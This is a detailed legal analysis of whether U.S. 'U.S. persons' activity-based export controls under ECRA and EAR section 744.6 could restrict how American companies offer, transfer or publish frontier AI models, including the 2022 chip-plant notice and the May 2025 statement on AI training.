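# Restricting Frontier AI by Controlling What U.S. Citizens and Companies May Do

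## Controls on items, on information and on activities

Export controls are laws that require people and companies to get government permission before passing certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign people. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the controls on "dual-use" products, which are civilian products that also have military uses, such as machine tools and advanced computer chips. Most of its rules apply only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreign person. A few restrict what Americans do, forbidding citizens and companies to help certain foreign weapons programs and intelligence services without a license, even when nothing is sent abroad. The official term for such a rule is a "U.S. persons" control. A more descriptive term is activity-based control, as opposed to item-based control, which applies to goods, software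 or technical information.

Since 2024, members of Congress have proposed extending activity-based controls to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. It is unsettled whether such a rule could lawfully restrict how a company offers these models to users or stop it from publishing their weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone can use to run a copy).

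### Three ways to help a missile laboratory

A government that wants to stop an American engineer from helping a missile laboratory abroad can control items, information or activities. A control on items can stop her from shipping the laboratory a valve, and a control on information can stop her from emailing it a drawing of the valve from home. If she instead flies there without equipment or drawings to take a job, the government can control the work she does.

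The governing U.S. statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), covers the valve and the drawing under the same power. Its definitions, in the U.S. Code chapter *Export Control Reform*, make an "item" any commodity, software or technology. "Technology" includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so the drawing is an item too.

The job falls under a separate power. In *Authority of the President*, also in the U.S. Code, Congress told the President to control the movement of items: exports, reexports (from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. It also told the President to control the activities of U.S. persons, "wherever located", relating to a closed list of subjects. These are nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for making chemical-weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear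 projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Congress added the word "security" in 2022. Artificial intelligence is not on the list, so under the present statute a rule on AI activities has to rely on one of the listed subjects.

Controls on items and information cover only part of the engineer's job. If she explains a controlled design to her new colleagues, she has released technology to them, even if she only talks. But she may spend her days on work that releases none, such as running tests or checking other people's arithmetic with textbook methods. The regulations once covered some of this work, since the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) treated the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" as a release. The later definition, which Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* sets out for its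 researchers, covers only inspection that reveals the technology and spoken or written exchange. The activity rule covers the rest of the job, because it applies to any contract, service or employment that the engineer knows may assist the laboratory's missile work.

The example assumes that the laboratory is in a country covered by the missile prohibition and that the engineer's job falls outside the State Department's arms regulations, known as ITAR. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the missile prohibition applies only to certain listed countries, and the whole rule does not apply where another department already requires a license. ITAR governs a good deal of real missile work.

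### The agency and its vocabulary

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, would deal with her. It draws most of its power from ECRA and issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The first question under these regulations is whether an item or activity is "subject to the EAR." Items usually are. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies the phrase to everything located in the United States, everything of U.S. origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with American content or technology. BIS's *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* lists only two categories of activity, the weapons and military-intelligence work already mentioned and anything that a specific BIS order forbids.

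An item can be subject to the EAR without requiring a license. A pencil in Ohio, for example, is subject to the EAR, but its owner can mail it to nearly anyone. A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that another rule restricts. Under the U.S. Code, BIS may attach conditions to a license, suspend it or revoke it. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. In many cases, the item's place on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive products, determines the answer. The regulations also include a fifth question, worded in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) as "What else do they do?" It covers conduct such as contracting, financing and freight forwarding in support of a weapons project, and is included because of the activity rule.

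That rule binds "U.S. persons", a wider class than citizens. BIS's definition also includes permanent residents, certain protected individuals such as refugees, companies organized under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Citizens keep that status abroad, so the engineer is still a U.S. person even if she moves away for good and works for a foreign employer.

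A foreign scientist on a work visa in California is also a U.S. person while in the country, but counts as a "foreign person" when receiving technology. Under BIS's *Export*, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. The definition excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer executes. Our engineer may therefore need a license to show the valve drawing to a visiting foreign colleague in her own office.

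Many of these rules, including the one about the job, depend on what the person knows. BIS (2024) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and that officials may infer this awareness when someone consciously disregards or willfully avoids the facts. So the engineer cannot protect herself by declining to ask what the laboratory builds.

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which specifies the items, destinations or activities of U.S. persons that now need a license. A company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as one that breaks a published rule. ECRA provides separately for notices about exports and notices about weapons-related activities. The letters appeal to the government because they are quick to issue. BIS wrote to chip companies in 2022 before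 it issued its public rule on chip exports to China that October. But the letters can treat companies unevenly. A lawyer in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that one company may receive a letter while its competitor does not, and that the competitor cannot learn of the restriction from the public list.

### Published information and fundamental research

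Information that anyone can obtain mostly lies outside the EAR. Under *Published*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, unclassified technology or software leaves BIS's jurisdiction once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. This can be done through an open website, a public library or a conference that anyone interested can attend. A manuscript sent to a journal also qualifies if the author intends it to become public. If the valve drawing appears in a textbook, the engineer can email it to the laboratory without making a controlled export. The two exceptions are certain encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, which stay under BIS's jurisdiction even if they are posted online.

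A second exclusion protects fundamental research, which is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. Under BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a result loses this protection once a researcher or company decides to keep it proprietary. An AI company can therefore rely on the exclusion for a paper it publishes on a training method, but not for weights it guards as a trade secret. Collaborations that stay within fundamental research are also not subject to the license requirements of BIS's Entity List, a register of foreign parties for whom exporters need special licenses.

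Both exclusions exempt information and software, but it is much less clear that they also exempt work. BIS wrote them into the activity rule for chipmaking but not into the older prohibitions on weapons support, so an engineer who relies entirely on public textbooks may still need a license for work that supports weapons.

ECRA also bars BIS from using the statute to restrict the export of items that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions law, shields from regulation. IEEPA shields "informational materials", with exceptions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay from June 2026, treats this as a limit that the EAR lacks. ECRA's text suggests otherwise, at least for items. The provision does not mention activities, which could matter a great deal if the government tried to use an activity rule to restrict publication.

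### How a frontier model reaches its users

A company can make a model available to foreign users through remote access, private transfer of the weights or open-weight release. Remote access is the usual commercial arrangement. According to Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), the leading American companies have traditionally kept their weights private, run the models on their own servers and sold access over a network. The customer sends a prompt and receives a reply.

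Export-control terms fit hosted models badly. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that customers never see the weights, architecture or source code, and that BIS has long classed cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. It concludes that calling a hosted model's reply a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". In June 2026, the Commerce Department nonetheless required a license for foreign nationals' access to two hosted Anthropic models.

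In a private transfer, the developer gives the weights themselves to a chosen recipient, such as a foreign partner or a data-center operator. The comparison with the engineer's drawing fits this case well, and the Harvard essay accepts that access to the weights is probably a release of technology. In January 2025, BIS created a list entry for such transfers, numbered 4E091, which covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). BIS never enforced the rule that contained the entry. It announced the rule's repeal in May 2025 and completed it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

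The same November rule extends item controls to address Chinese companies that rent American chips over a network. Under its new requirement, a seller needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center that will supply such companies with significant computing power. There is no equivalent shipment to control when a model runs on a server in the United States.

Open-weight release means posting the weights for anyone to download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the practical difficulty that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. There is also a legal difficulty, because weights on a public website look like published software or technology, and so appear to leave the EAR as soon as they are posted. Even the 2025 list entry excluded open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's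 *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

### The appeal of activity rules

Item controls have two weaknesses as a way to restrict frontier models. They require an export, and remote access may not count as one. They also usually require a listed item, and model weights are not currently listed. An activity rule requires neither, but the government has to show that a U.S. person did something knowing that it might help achieve a prohibited purpose.

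In a 2024 summary of the ENFORCE Act, a bill to give BIS clear authority over AI systems, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that BIS lacked clear power to control transfers of the systems themselves. It proposed "U.S. persons controls" that could, for example, require leading American laboratories to carry out security checks before collaborating with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. It also warned that American researchers could work in Chinese laboratories on AI capable of helping to make bioweapons, "with no way for BIS to respond". That warning was too broad, because the existing rule already forbids U.S. persons from knowingly supporting biological weapons anywhere in the world. But the rule does not cover a researcher who builds a general-purpose model at a commercial laboratory and knows of no weapons program that will use it.

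That gap exists because activity rules don't require an export, but they do require a link between the American's act and a particular foreign use. The engineer creates that link by taking the job at the missile laboratory. A company that sells access to millions of customers, or posts weights for anyone to download, has no particular recipient in mind, though it can be nearly certain that some foreign army will be among the users.

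### How the First Amendment applies

The other limit is the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. How strictly courts review a law depends on what it restricts. A law against shipping a valve restricts only conduct and raises no speech question. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card, the Supreme Court held that the government may punish expressive conduct if the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burdens speech no more than that interest requires.

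When a law restricts speech, courts ask whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the subject or message, as a ban on explaining missile guidance would. Content-based laws generally face strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would work. Few laws pass this test. Content-neutral laws, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume, face intermediate scrutiny, and governments win many of these cases. Under this test, which is close to the one in *O'Brien*, the government's interest must be important and the law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

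A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops speech before it happens, often by requiring permission first. Courts presume such restraints invalid, and in 1971 the government failed to overcome that presumption when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge. An export license is also a form of advance permission. Requiring one for a valve is unremarkable, but requiring one for a drawing, a lecture or a file on a public website invites comparison with film licensing.

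It is uncertain where model weights belong in this scheme. Vagle thinks it unclear whether they are speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. A rule on activities makes the problem harder, because the government can describe almost anything as an activity, including publication. It is not settled whether a court would accept that description when a company has done nothing for a foreign military except offer it the same model, or the same file, that it offers everyone.

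## The rule against U.S. persons supporting foreign weapons programs

Section 744.6 of the EAR would stop the engineer from working at the missile laboratory. It is the obvious model for an activity control on AI, because the rule already exists and Congress has since written BIS's authority for it into statute. The section's wording largely determines how far BIS could go, without a new law, against a company that serves a foreign army or posts its model's weights.

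### From the Gulf War to the 2022 amendment

In March 1991, a week after the Gulf War ended, the White House (1991) announced new export controls against the spread of missiles and of chemical and biological weapons. The controls covered chemicals, equipment and whole factories, as well as the activities of citizens who "know or are informed that their efforts will assist" such a foreign program. Either knowledge or official notice still triggers the rule. The Commerce Department wrote restrictions on activities into its regulations that year, under the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), these restrictions also covered nuclear weapons and people who only transported goods for a weapons project.

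From 1994 the rule depended on emergency powers. In September, President Clinton ordered the Commerce Department to keep regulating U.S. persons' activities (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1994). In November he replaced that order with Executive Order 12938, *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994), which declared a national emergency under IEEPA and other laws and directed the department to prevent U.S. persons from taking part in activities that "could contribute" to the spread of these weapons. An emergency of this kind lapses unless the President renews it every year.

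Congress gave the rule a permanent basis in 2018 through two provisions of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), both in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Section 4812 grants the general power over activities "relating to specific" weapons, projects and foreign services. Section 4813 requires U.S. persons to get a Commerce Department license for activities that "may support" the design, production, use or repair of the listed weapons. Foreign intelligence services appear in section 4812 but not in the licensing provision.

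In a January 2021 rule, BIS added military intelligence to section 744.6, although it acknowledged that the licensing provision did not specifically direct it to do so (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). It relied instead on a general clause in ECRA that lets the Secretary of Commerce take any other necessary action the law does not prohibit.

The same rule also extended the license requirement to less direct support for weapons projects. Previously, a U.S. person needed a license for services that she knew would "directly assist" a listed project. BIS dropped "directly" and required only that the services support the project. It also corrected a drafting error. The EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, so an end use had to involve all six to be covered as "use". BIS replaced the word with the six activities joined by "or". It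 expected all the changes together to add no more than 40 license applications a year.

In December 2022, Congress changed ECRA's phrase "foreign military intelligence services" to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". This added security services and also made "military" a separate category from "intelligence". Since then, BIS has had statutory power over American help to specific foreign armed forces, whether or not they gather intelligence. BIS has not yet written that power into section 744.6.

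### What the rule forbids

Section 744.6 prohibits U.S. persons from "supporting" any of five things without a license. Each prohibition covers its own set of countries and has its own standard for deciding license applications.

| What the American may not support | Where the prohibition applies | How BIS decides an application |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Every country except those on an exempt list | Denial if the help would make a material contribution |
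| Missiles | Countries of missile-technology concern and countries under a unilateral U.S. embargo | Denial if the help would make a material contribution |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Worldwide | Denial if the help would make a material contribution |
| Whole plants for making certain chemical-weapons precursors | Countries outside the Australia Group, a club of states that coordinate chemical and biological export controls | Denial if the help would make a material contribution |
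| Military-intelligence end uses and end users | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and countries that the United States embargoes or lists as supporters of terrorism | Presumption of denial |

The weapons prohibitions apply only when someone is working on a weapon, at any stage from design to refurbishing. The military-intelligence prohibition also covers help to listed end users, even if the work has nothing to do with spying. For example, it covers an American who repairs the payroll system of a Chinese military-intelligence unit. This matters for general-purpose AI, which such a unit might use mostly for office work.

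Congress ordered the Secretary to deny any application for help that would make a material contribution to one of the listed weapons, so BIS could not license such help even in return for good safeguards or monitoring. BIS itself set the presumption of denial for military intelligence cases, and an applicant can try to overcome it.

The Code of Federal Regulations defines four forms of "support." A U.S. person may not ship or transmit an item from one foreign country to another, transfer it within a foreign country, or facilitate any of these, if she knows that one of the listed programs or services will use the item. These provisions apply only to items that are not subject to the EAR, since other sections control items that are. An American trader who sends a German-made valve from Hamburg to the missile laboratory breaks the rule, even though the valve is not an American product.

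The remaining provision is much wider. It forbids "Performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a listed end use or end user. Its open-ended list of examples includes financing, freight forwarding, negotiating, buying, storing and loaning. It covers the engineer's job, and it would also cover an AI company that adapted a model for a Chinese military-intelligence unit, no matter where the company's servers were.

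Under the definition, a shipper has to know that a listed program *will* use the item, while someone who performs a service has to know only that it *may* assist or benefit one. The EAR's loose definition of "know" widens both parts. A footnote in an older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 15* adds that this definition includes "reason to know". If a court applied these words as broadly as they allow, almost any service open to the public would need a license, because a company can nearly always foresee that some spy agency might benefit from it. BIS cannot have read them that way in 2021, when it forecast only 40 more applications a year.

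### Notices and penalties

BIS can also send an is-informed letter, or publish a notice to everyone, about an activity that "could involve" support. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct an individual notice. If the notice is oral, a written version must follow within two working days. Once notified, the recipient can no longer claim not to know who might benefit. This power matters for AI because BIS could use it to turn a vague standard into a definite order about a named model. BIS has used it for advanced chipmaking in China, by notifying all U.S. persons at once.

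The regulation is broader than the statute on this point. Under section 4813 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary may give notice if an activity "involves the types of movement, service, or support" that the licensing provision describes. BIS changed "involves" to "could involve", so it can give notice about activities that only might involve them. A company could object that Congress required actual support. BIS could reply that Congress already allowed for possible support, because the licensing provision covers activities that "may support" a weapon.

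Notices about military intelligence are also weaker because the licensing provision lists weapons, plants and nuclear ships, but not foreign intelligence services. BIS would have to argue that "types of" support refers to the kind of help rather than the recipient, or rely on the general clause it used in 2021. A notice that a model could help to make biological weapons would have a stronger statutory basis than one about a foreign intelligence agency.

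For a willful violation, ECRA allows a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving willfulness, and can bar the violator from exporting. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $374,474 by 2025. It remains the same in 2026 because a lapse in government funding left the White House budget office without the October 2025 price data it needed, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* includes export-control penalties among those that stayed at their 2025 level.

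These maximum penalties suit a sale better than a free release. If nobody paid, twice the value of the transaction would be little or nothing, so the fixed sum would apply. The total would then depend on the number of violations, and section 744.6 does not specify whether posting a file is a single violation or whether each forbidden download counts separately.

### The unfinished 2024 expansion

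In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed using the power Congress had granted it in 2022 to replace the military-intelligence prohibition with three broader ones. One would have required U.S. persons to get a license to support the armed forces, including mercenaries and irregular forces, of Macau or any country under a U.S. arms embargo. Another would have required a license to support "military-production activity" for the same places. BIS gave the example of helping an electronics company develop integrated circuits that a targeted country's armed services had ordered.

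The proposed prohibition on supporting intelligence agencies went further, covering civilian as well as military agencies, and their private contractors, from 45 countries and territories. The list included China and Russia, but also Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Vietnam. BIS said that U.S. persons would need permission even to provide these agencies with information-technology services for ordinary business. An AI assistant that drafted routine letters for an Emirati intelligence agency would be such a service. A companion proposal dealt with foreign security services.

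BIS tried to limit the burden of checking customers. For companies that merely support a foreign military, Americans would have had to check the Entity List for a particular footnote instead of investigating each company's business. They would still have had to make their own inquiries about armed forces, intelligence agencies and military production. BIS estimated that the proposal would add 150 submissions a year, a small number for such broad rules.

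None of this had become law by August 13, 2026, nearly two years after the comment period closed in September 2024. The Code of Federal Regulations still contained the old military-intelligence prohibition, with no entry for ordinary armed forces, civilian intelligence agencies or military production. Section 744.6 therefore allows an American consultant to set up office software for a Chinese army logistics unit, but not for the army's intelligence arm, though sanctions or the State Department's arms rules may still prohibit the logistics work. BIS could revive the expansion quickly because ECRA exempts its rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first; its 2024 request for comments was voluntary.

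### The missing exclusion for published information

The proposal would also have settled how the five prohibitions on support in paragraph (b) apply to published information and fundamental research. The current rule leaves this open because its written exclusion for such material covers only the chipmaking rule in paragraph (c)(2).

When a drafter includes an exception in one paragraph and omits it from the next, lawyers ordinarily infer that the difference was intentional. The definition of support adds to the problem for publishers. Its shipping provisions apply to "any item not subject to the EAR". Published software is exempt from the item controls because it is not subject to the EAR, but read literally, the shipping provisions cover it for the same reason.

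In 2024 BIS took the opposite view, saying it was "longstanding policy" that the activity restrictions do not cover activities related to items excluded by section 734.3(b) of the EAR. Those items include published material, university course teaching and the results of fundamental research. The proposed text would have amended the definition of support to exclude "Activities related to items described in § 734.3(b)". BIS presented this as a clarification of the existing rule.

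The policy and the text can be reconciled, at least for shipments. An item can be outside the EAR because it never came within them, like the German valve, or because section 734.3(b) excludes it, like a public file. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the shipping provisions in 2021, it explained that it wanted them to apply to foreign-origin items. On that account, the words "not subject to the EAR" were written with items like the valve in mind, not files on a public website. This seems the better reading, but it rests on explanations that BIS published alongside its rules, not on the words of the prohibition.

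A developer could not fully rely on the policy statement. It appears in the preamble to a rule that BIS has not adopted. The statement would help a defendant argue that she had no fair warning of a different reading, but BIS could announce a new policy for the future.

Read literally, the proposed exclusion would also have let U.S. persons give hands-on help with any open-weight model to the agencies the rule is meant to isolate. For example, an American might download an open-weight model, install it for a Chinese military-intelligence unit and train the staff to use it. That is a service to a listed end user, but it is also an activity "related to" a published item, so the exclusion would have covered it. BIS could argue that the help relates to the customer as much as to the model, but the proposed text did not make that distinction.

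### Whether posting weights is "support"

Suppose an American company uploads a model's weights in California and lets anyone in the world download them for free. The company has no dealings with foreign weapons programs or intelligence services, but expects some of them to download a copy.

The provision on shipping between foreign countries is a poor fit for a download that starts in California. It also applies only to items that are not subject to the EAR, so it does not cover weights in the United States before they are published. The government's best case would involve servers abroad. If the company keeps a public copy in Singapore and a user in Shanghai downloads it, the company has arguably transmitted an item not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. A copy on a server in Shanghai could raise the same issue under the provision on transfers within a country. In both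 cases, the government would still have to prove that the company knew a listed program or service would use the file.

The rule's ban on facilitation could cover more conduct. Once the weights are public, a user in one foreign country can pass them to a weapons laboratory in another, which the American company made possible by releasing them. But the rule forbids facilitating "such" a shipment, meaning one that the person knows will end up with a listed user. A natural reading is that this covers help with a particular transaction, such as booking the freight or introducing the buyer. If making a shipment possible were enough, the rule would also cover anyone who wrote a chemistry textbook that reached a weapons laboratory.

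The provision on contracts, services and employment gives the government its strongest argument. Running a public download site is a service in the everyday sense, and the provision's examples include storing and loaning. Many open-weight releases come with a license agreement, which a prosecutor could call a contract with each user. The service or contract need only be one that "may assist or benefit" a listed user. If the company has read credible reports that a Chinese military-intelligence institute built a tool on its last model, it has good reason to think the institute may benefit from the next one.

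The company could answer that one performs a contract, service or employment *for* someone. The examples in the rule are mostly commercial dealings, in which the American has a counterparty or handles particular goods, and a court would probably read "service" in light of those examples. A license agreement usually gives the downloader permission and requires little of the developer. The company could also argue that ECRA authorizes control of activities "relating to *specific*" weapons and foreign services, and that releasing a file to the whole world doesn't relate to any particular intelligence service. The government would respond that BIS was specific when it defined military-intelligence users and listed their countries, and that Congress did not require the American to have one of them in mind.

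The company has the stronger argument under the present text. The wide reading would require a license for almost all free software, and BIS has said that it never intended this. The company's argument weakens as the release comes to resemble a delivery. If a listed institute asks for the weights and the company posts them publicly in response, the company has a known recipient and has met its request. Private technical help after the release would be even easier to call a service. Publishing the file might not excuse that help, because paragraph (b) has no written exclusion for the company to invoke.

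BIS could try to avoid these disputes by notifying the company that posting a particular model "could involve" support. That would settle most arguments about knowledge, but the company could still argue that posting is not a contract, service or employment, and so is not a type of support that a notice can cover. BIS could respond by amending its definition of support. It would have some room to do so for weapons, because Congress authorized licenses for "activities that may support" them and did not limit support to services. But a definition that named publication would invite an immediate First Amendment challenge.

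Even a broader definition would not cover purely domestic deployment. The prohibition on biological weapons comes closest, because it applies worldwide and the statute does not specify "foreign" biological weapons. But BIS would still have to identify a weapons project, and a company that offers an AI assistant to hospitals in Ohio is not supporting one. Officials who feared that the assistant would deceive its users or help American criminals break into banks would need a different law.

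## From chip plants to AI training: applying the rule to AI since 2022

BIS has used section 744.6 twice to slow the development of AI in China. In October 2022 it notified all U.S. persons that they needed a license to help Chinese plants make advanced chips. In May 2025 it warned that they might also need one to help train an AI model for a Chinese company. The 2022 notice applies to those who know what a factory makes, while the 2025 warning applies only to those who know that the model will serve a weapons program or a military-intelligence agency.

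### The 2022 notice on Chinese chip plants

BIS released the notice on October 7, 2022, as part of a larger rule, which it later revised in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Most of that rule restricted items, such as advanced chips and the computers that contain them. But a Chinese chip plant could also buy machines from Dutch or Japanese companies, and some of those machines were not subject to the EAR. The notice targeted the Americans who often sold, installed and repaired them.

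The ordinary prohibitions on weapons support would rarely have stopped U.S. persons from working for Chinese chip plants. A technician who repairs an etching machine in Wuhan seldom knows who will use the finished chips, so the government could not easily prove that she knowingly helped a weapons program. BIS avoided this problem by using its power to give notice. It informed U.S. persons that certain work for chip plants "could involve 'support' for the weapons of mass destruction-related end uses", according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

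That conclusion depends on several steps. Advanced chips go into supercomputers and AI systems, which weapons designers can use to simulate explosions or missile flight. A person who helps make the chips could therefore be helping to make the weapons. BIS did not have to show that any particular plant had sold a chip to a weapons laboratory.

The technician needs a license if she knows that the plant makes "advanced-node" chips, which in 2022 included processors made with 14- or 16-nanometer technology or better. If she doesn't know how advanced the plant's chips are, she still needs one for certain listed tools and materials. She also needs one to deliver the most sensitive machines, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The original notice covered plants in China, and BIS has since extended it to Macau and all countries under a U.S. arms embargo.

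The government's aims went well beyond weapons of mass destruction. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes China's use of AI for military modernization and surveillance as a leading rationale for the 2022 controls. But BIS had no clear statutory power over American help to ordinary foreign armed forces or security services until Congress added them to ECRA in December 2022. Weapons of mass destruction gave BIS a firmer legal basis. A company could argue that the weapons link was a pretext, but BIS could reply that the chips are useful for designing such weapons and that a control can be lawful even if it also serves other purposes.

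### What happened to American staff

The notice took effect within days. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rule covered. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 publicly listed Chinese chip companies. That count left out engineers, junior managers and anyone at an unlisted company, so the total must have been higher. An American whose job fell under the notice could quit, apply for a license that BIS would probably refuse, or give up U.S. citizenship.

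BIS narrowed the notice in October 2023 as part of a package that otherwise tightened the chip controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the package as an effort to close loopholes. The first change limited the kinds of work that need a license. The 2022 notice had covered anyone who "facilitated" a shipment, which might have included the clerk who booked the freight. The revised text covers only people who authorize a shipment, carry out the delivery or service the equipment. It excludes people who do clerical work or merely implement someone else's decision to approve a shipment.

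BIS also exempted many individuals based on their employer. The notice no longer applies to a person who works for a company headquartered in the United States or in one of a group of friendly countries, unless a company based in China or another embargoed country owns most of the employer. The friendly countries include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The exemption does not cover companies themselves, so an American subsidiary of a Dutch toolmaker is still bound even if its technicians are not. Freelancers have to check each client separately, because the exemption for working for one client does not cover the same work for a Chinese company.

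As a result, two Americans repairing identical Dutch machines at the same plant in Wuhan can face different rules. Under the notice, the one employed by the Dutch manufacturer does not need a license, but the one employed by the plant does, and BIS will usually presume that it should refuse it. The exemption leaves allied governments to decide what their own toolmakers may do in China, while making it hard for Chinese plants to hire Americans directly for this work.

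Even at its broadest, the notice covered only people who shipped an item, helped to ship it or serviced it. An American who designs processors for a Chinese company but never approves a delivery or works on the production equipment is outside it. BIS could not simply reuse this wording for AI, because a person can help to train a model without shipping or servicing anything. The 2023 limits would not protect that person from the older prohibitions on supporting weapons programs and military intelligence, which BIS made clear the limits do not narrow.

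### The May 2025 statement on AI training

On May 13, 2025, BIS (2025) published a policy statement listing three activities that might require a license when they help to train AI models for parties based in Macau or in countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China. This was more limited than issuing a notice like the earlier one for AI, which could, for example, have told all U.S. persons that helping to train any very large model for a Chinese company "could involve" support for weapons.

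Two of the activities involve chips. A company may need a license to supply advanced chips to a data-center operator that it knows will use them for such training. An operator that already has the chips may need a license to start using them for that purpose or to let someone else do so. The third activity is support, which can require a license even if no chips change hands. This applies to a U.S. person who provides any support, or performs "any contract, service, or employment", knowing that it will be used for the training or may assist it.

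All three depend on a condition BIS placed above the list: there must be knowledge that the model "will be used for a WMD or military-intelligence end use/user". It is therefore not enough for the U.S. person to know about the training. An American who tunes a customer-service chatbot for a Chinese airline knows she is helping to train a model for a Chinese company. But if she has no reason to think a weapons program or military-intelligence agency will use it, the statement does not indicate that she needs a license.

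BIS could not have removed that condition through guidance alone. It would have had to give notice, and a notice to all U.S. persons has to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) classes the May statement as nonregulatory guidance. Any duty to get a license therefore has to come from the regulation itself, which the statement does not match exactly.

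The regulation is stricter than BIS's statement about what counts as support. The statement referred to knowledge that the model *will* be used by a listed user, whereas section 744.6 requires only that the American know her service *may* assist or benefit one. Someone who relied on the statement could argue that she had no fair warning of the stricter standard, but she might not win.

The statement refers to all the arms-embargoed countries, but the military-intelligence prohibition covers only some of them. Lebanon, for example, is under the embargo but is not on the military-intelligence list, so an American who tuned a model for Lebanon's military-intelligence service would not need a license under that prohibition, although other laws might apply.

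In the statement, BIS also warned foreign companies that it might add them to the Entity List for training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses, even if they had broken no rule. This lets BIS pressure a Chinese cloud company, or a data center in Malaysia that serves it, without proving what anyone knew about the model's eventual user.

Some accounts of the statement leave out its main condition, which concerns weapons and military intelligence. WilmerHale includes the condition when introducing the listed activities, but omits it from its closing paragraph, which describes the controls as applying to support given with knowledge that it may assist AI training for parties "in or headquartered in China". Someone who read only that paragraph could conclude that nearly every American at a Chinese AI laboratory needs a license. An American working at one might then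 leave a lawful job, and a legislator might think BIS had already imposed a general ban on helping Chinese AI developers.

WilmerHale also argues, partly correctly, that the guidance gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger license requirements. After May 2025 it is harder for an American to claim that she never thought AI training could help a military-intelligence agency. But a general warning does not identify who will use a particular model. BIS would still need evidence about the customer, such as a contract, a suspicious request or a question she deliberately did not ask.

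### A consultant and a Chinese cloud company

Suppose a cloud company in Hangzhou hires a consultant in Seattle to tune a language model. She is a U.S. person, and the company is headquartered in an embargoed country. Her work probably counts as training, which BIS defines as feeding a model large quantities of data while an optimization algorithm improves its performance. Tuning does this with less data than the original training run. Writing instructions for a finished model would not meet the definition, but it could still be a "service" under section 744.6.

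She learns that the cloud company has a military customer. Whether she needs a license depends on who the customer is and what it will receive:

- If an army logistics unit wants the model to plan deliveries, section 744.6 does not require a license, because the unit is not part of military intelligence.
- If a military-intelligence unit has ordered the model, she needs a license and BIS will presume that it should refuse. It makes no difference that the cloud company pays her and that she never deals with the unit.
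- If a missile-design institute has ordered the model to help develop missiles, she also needs a license. BIS must refuse if her work would make a material contribution.

The hardest case is a general-purpose model that the cloud company plans to offer to all its customers, including a military-intelligence unit. If the consultant knows that the unit is very likely to use the model, the government could argue that this meets the condition in the May statement, because "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. Her best response would be that she is improving a commercial product, not supporting a particular agency.

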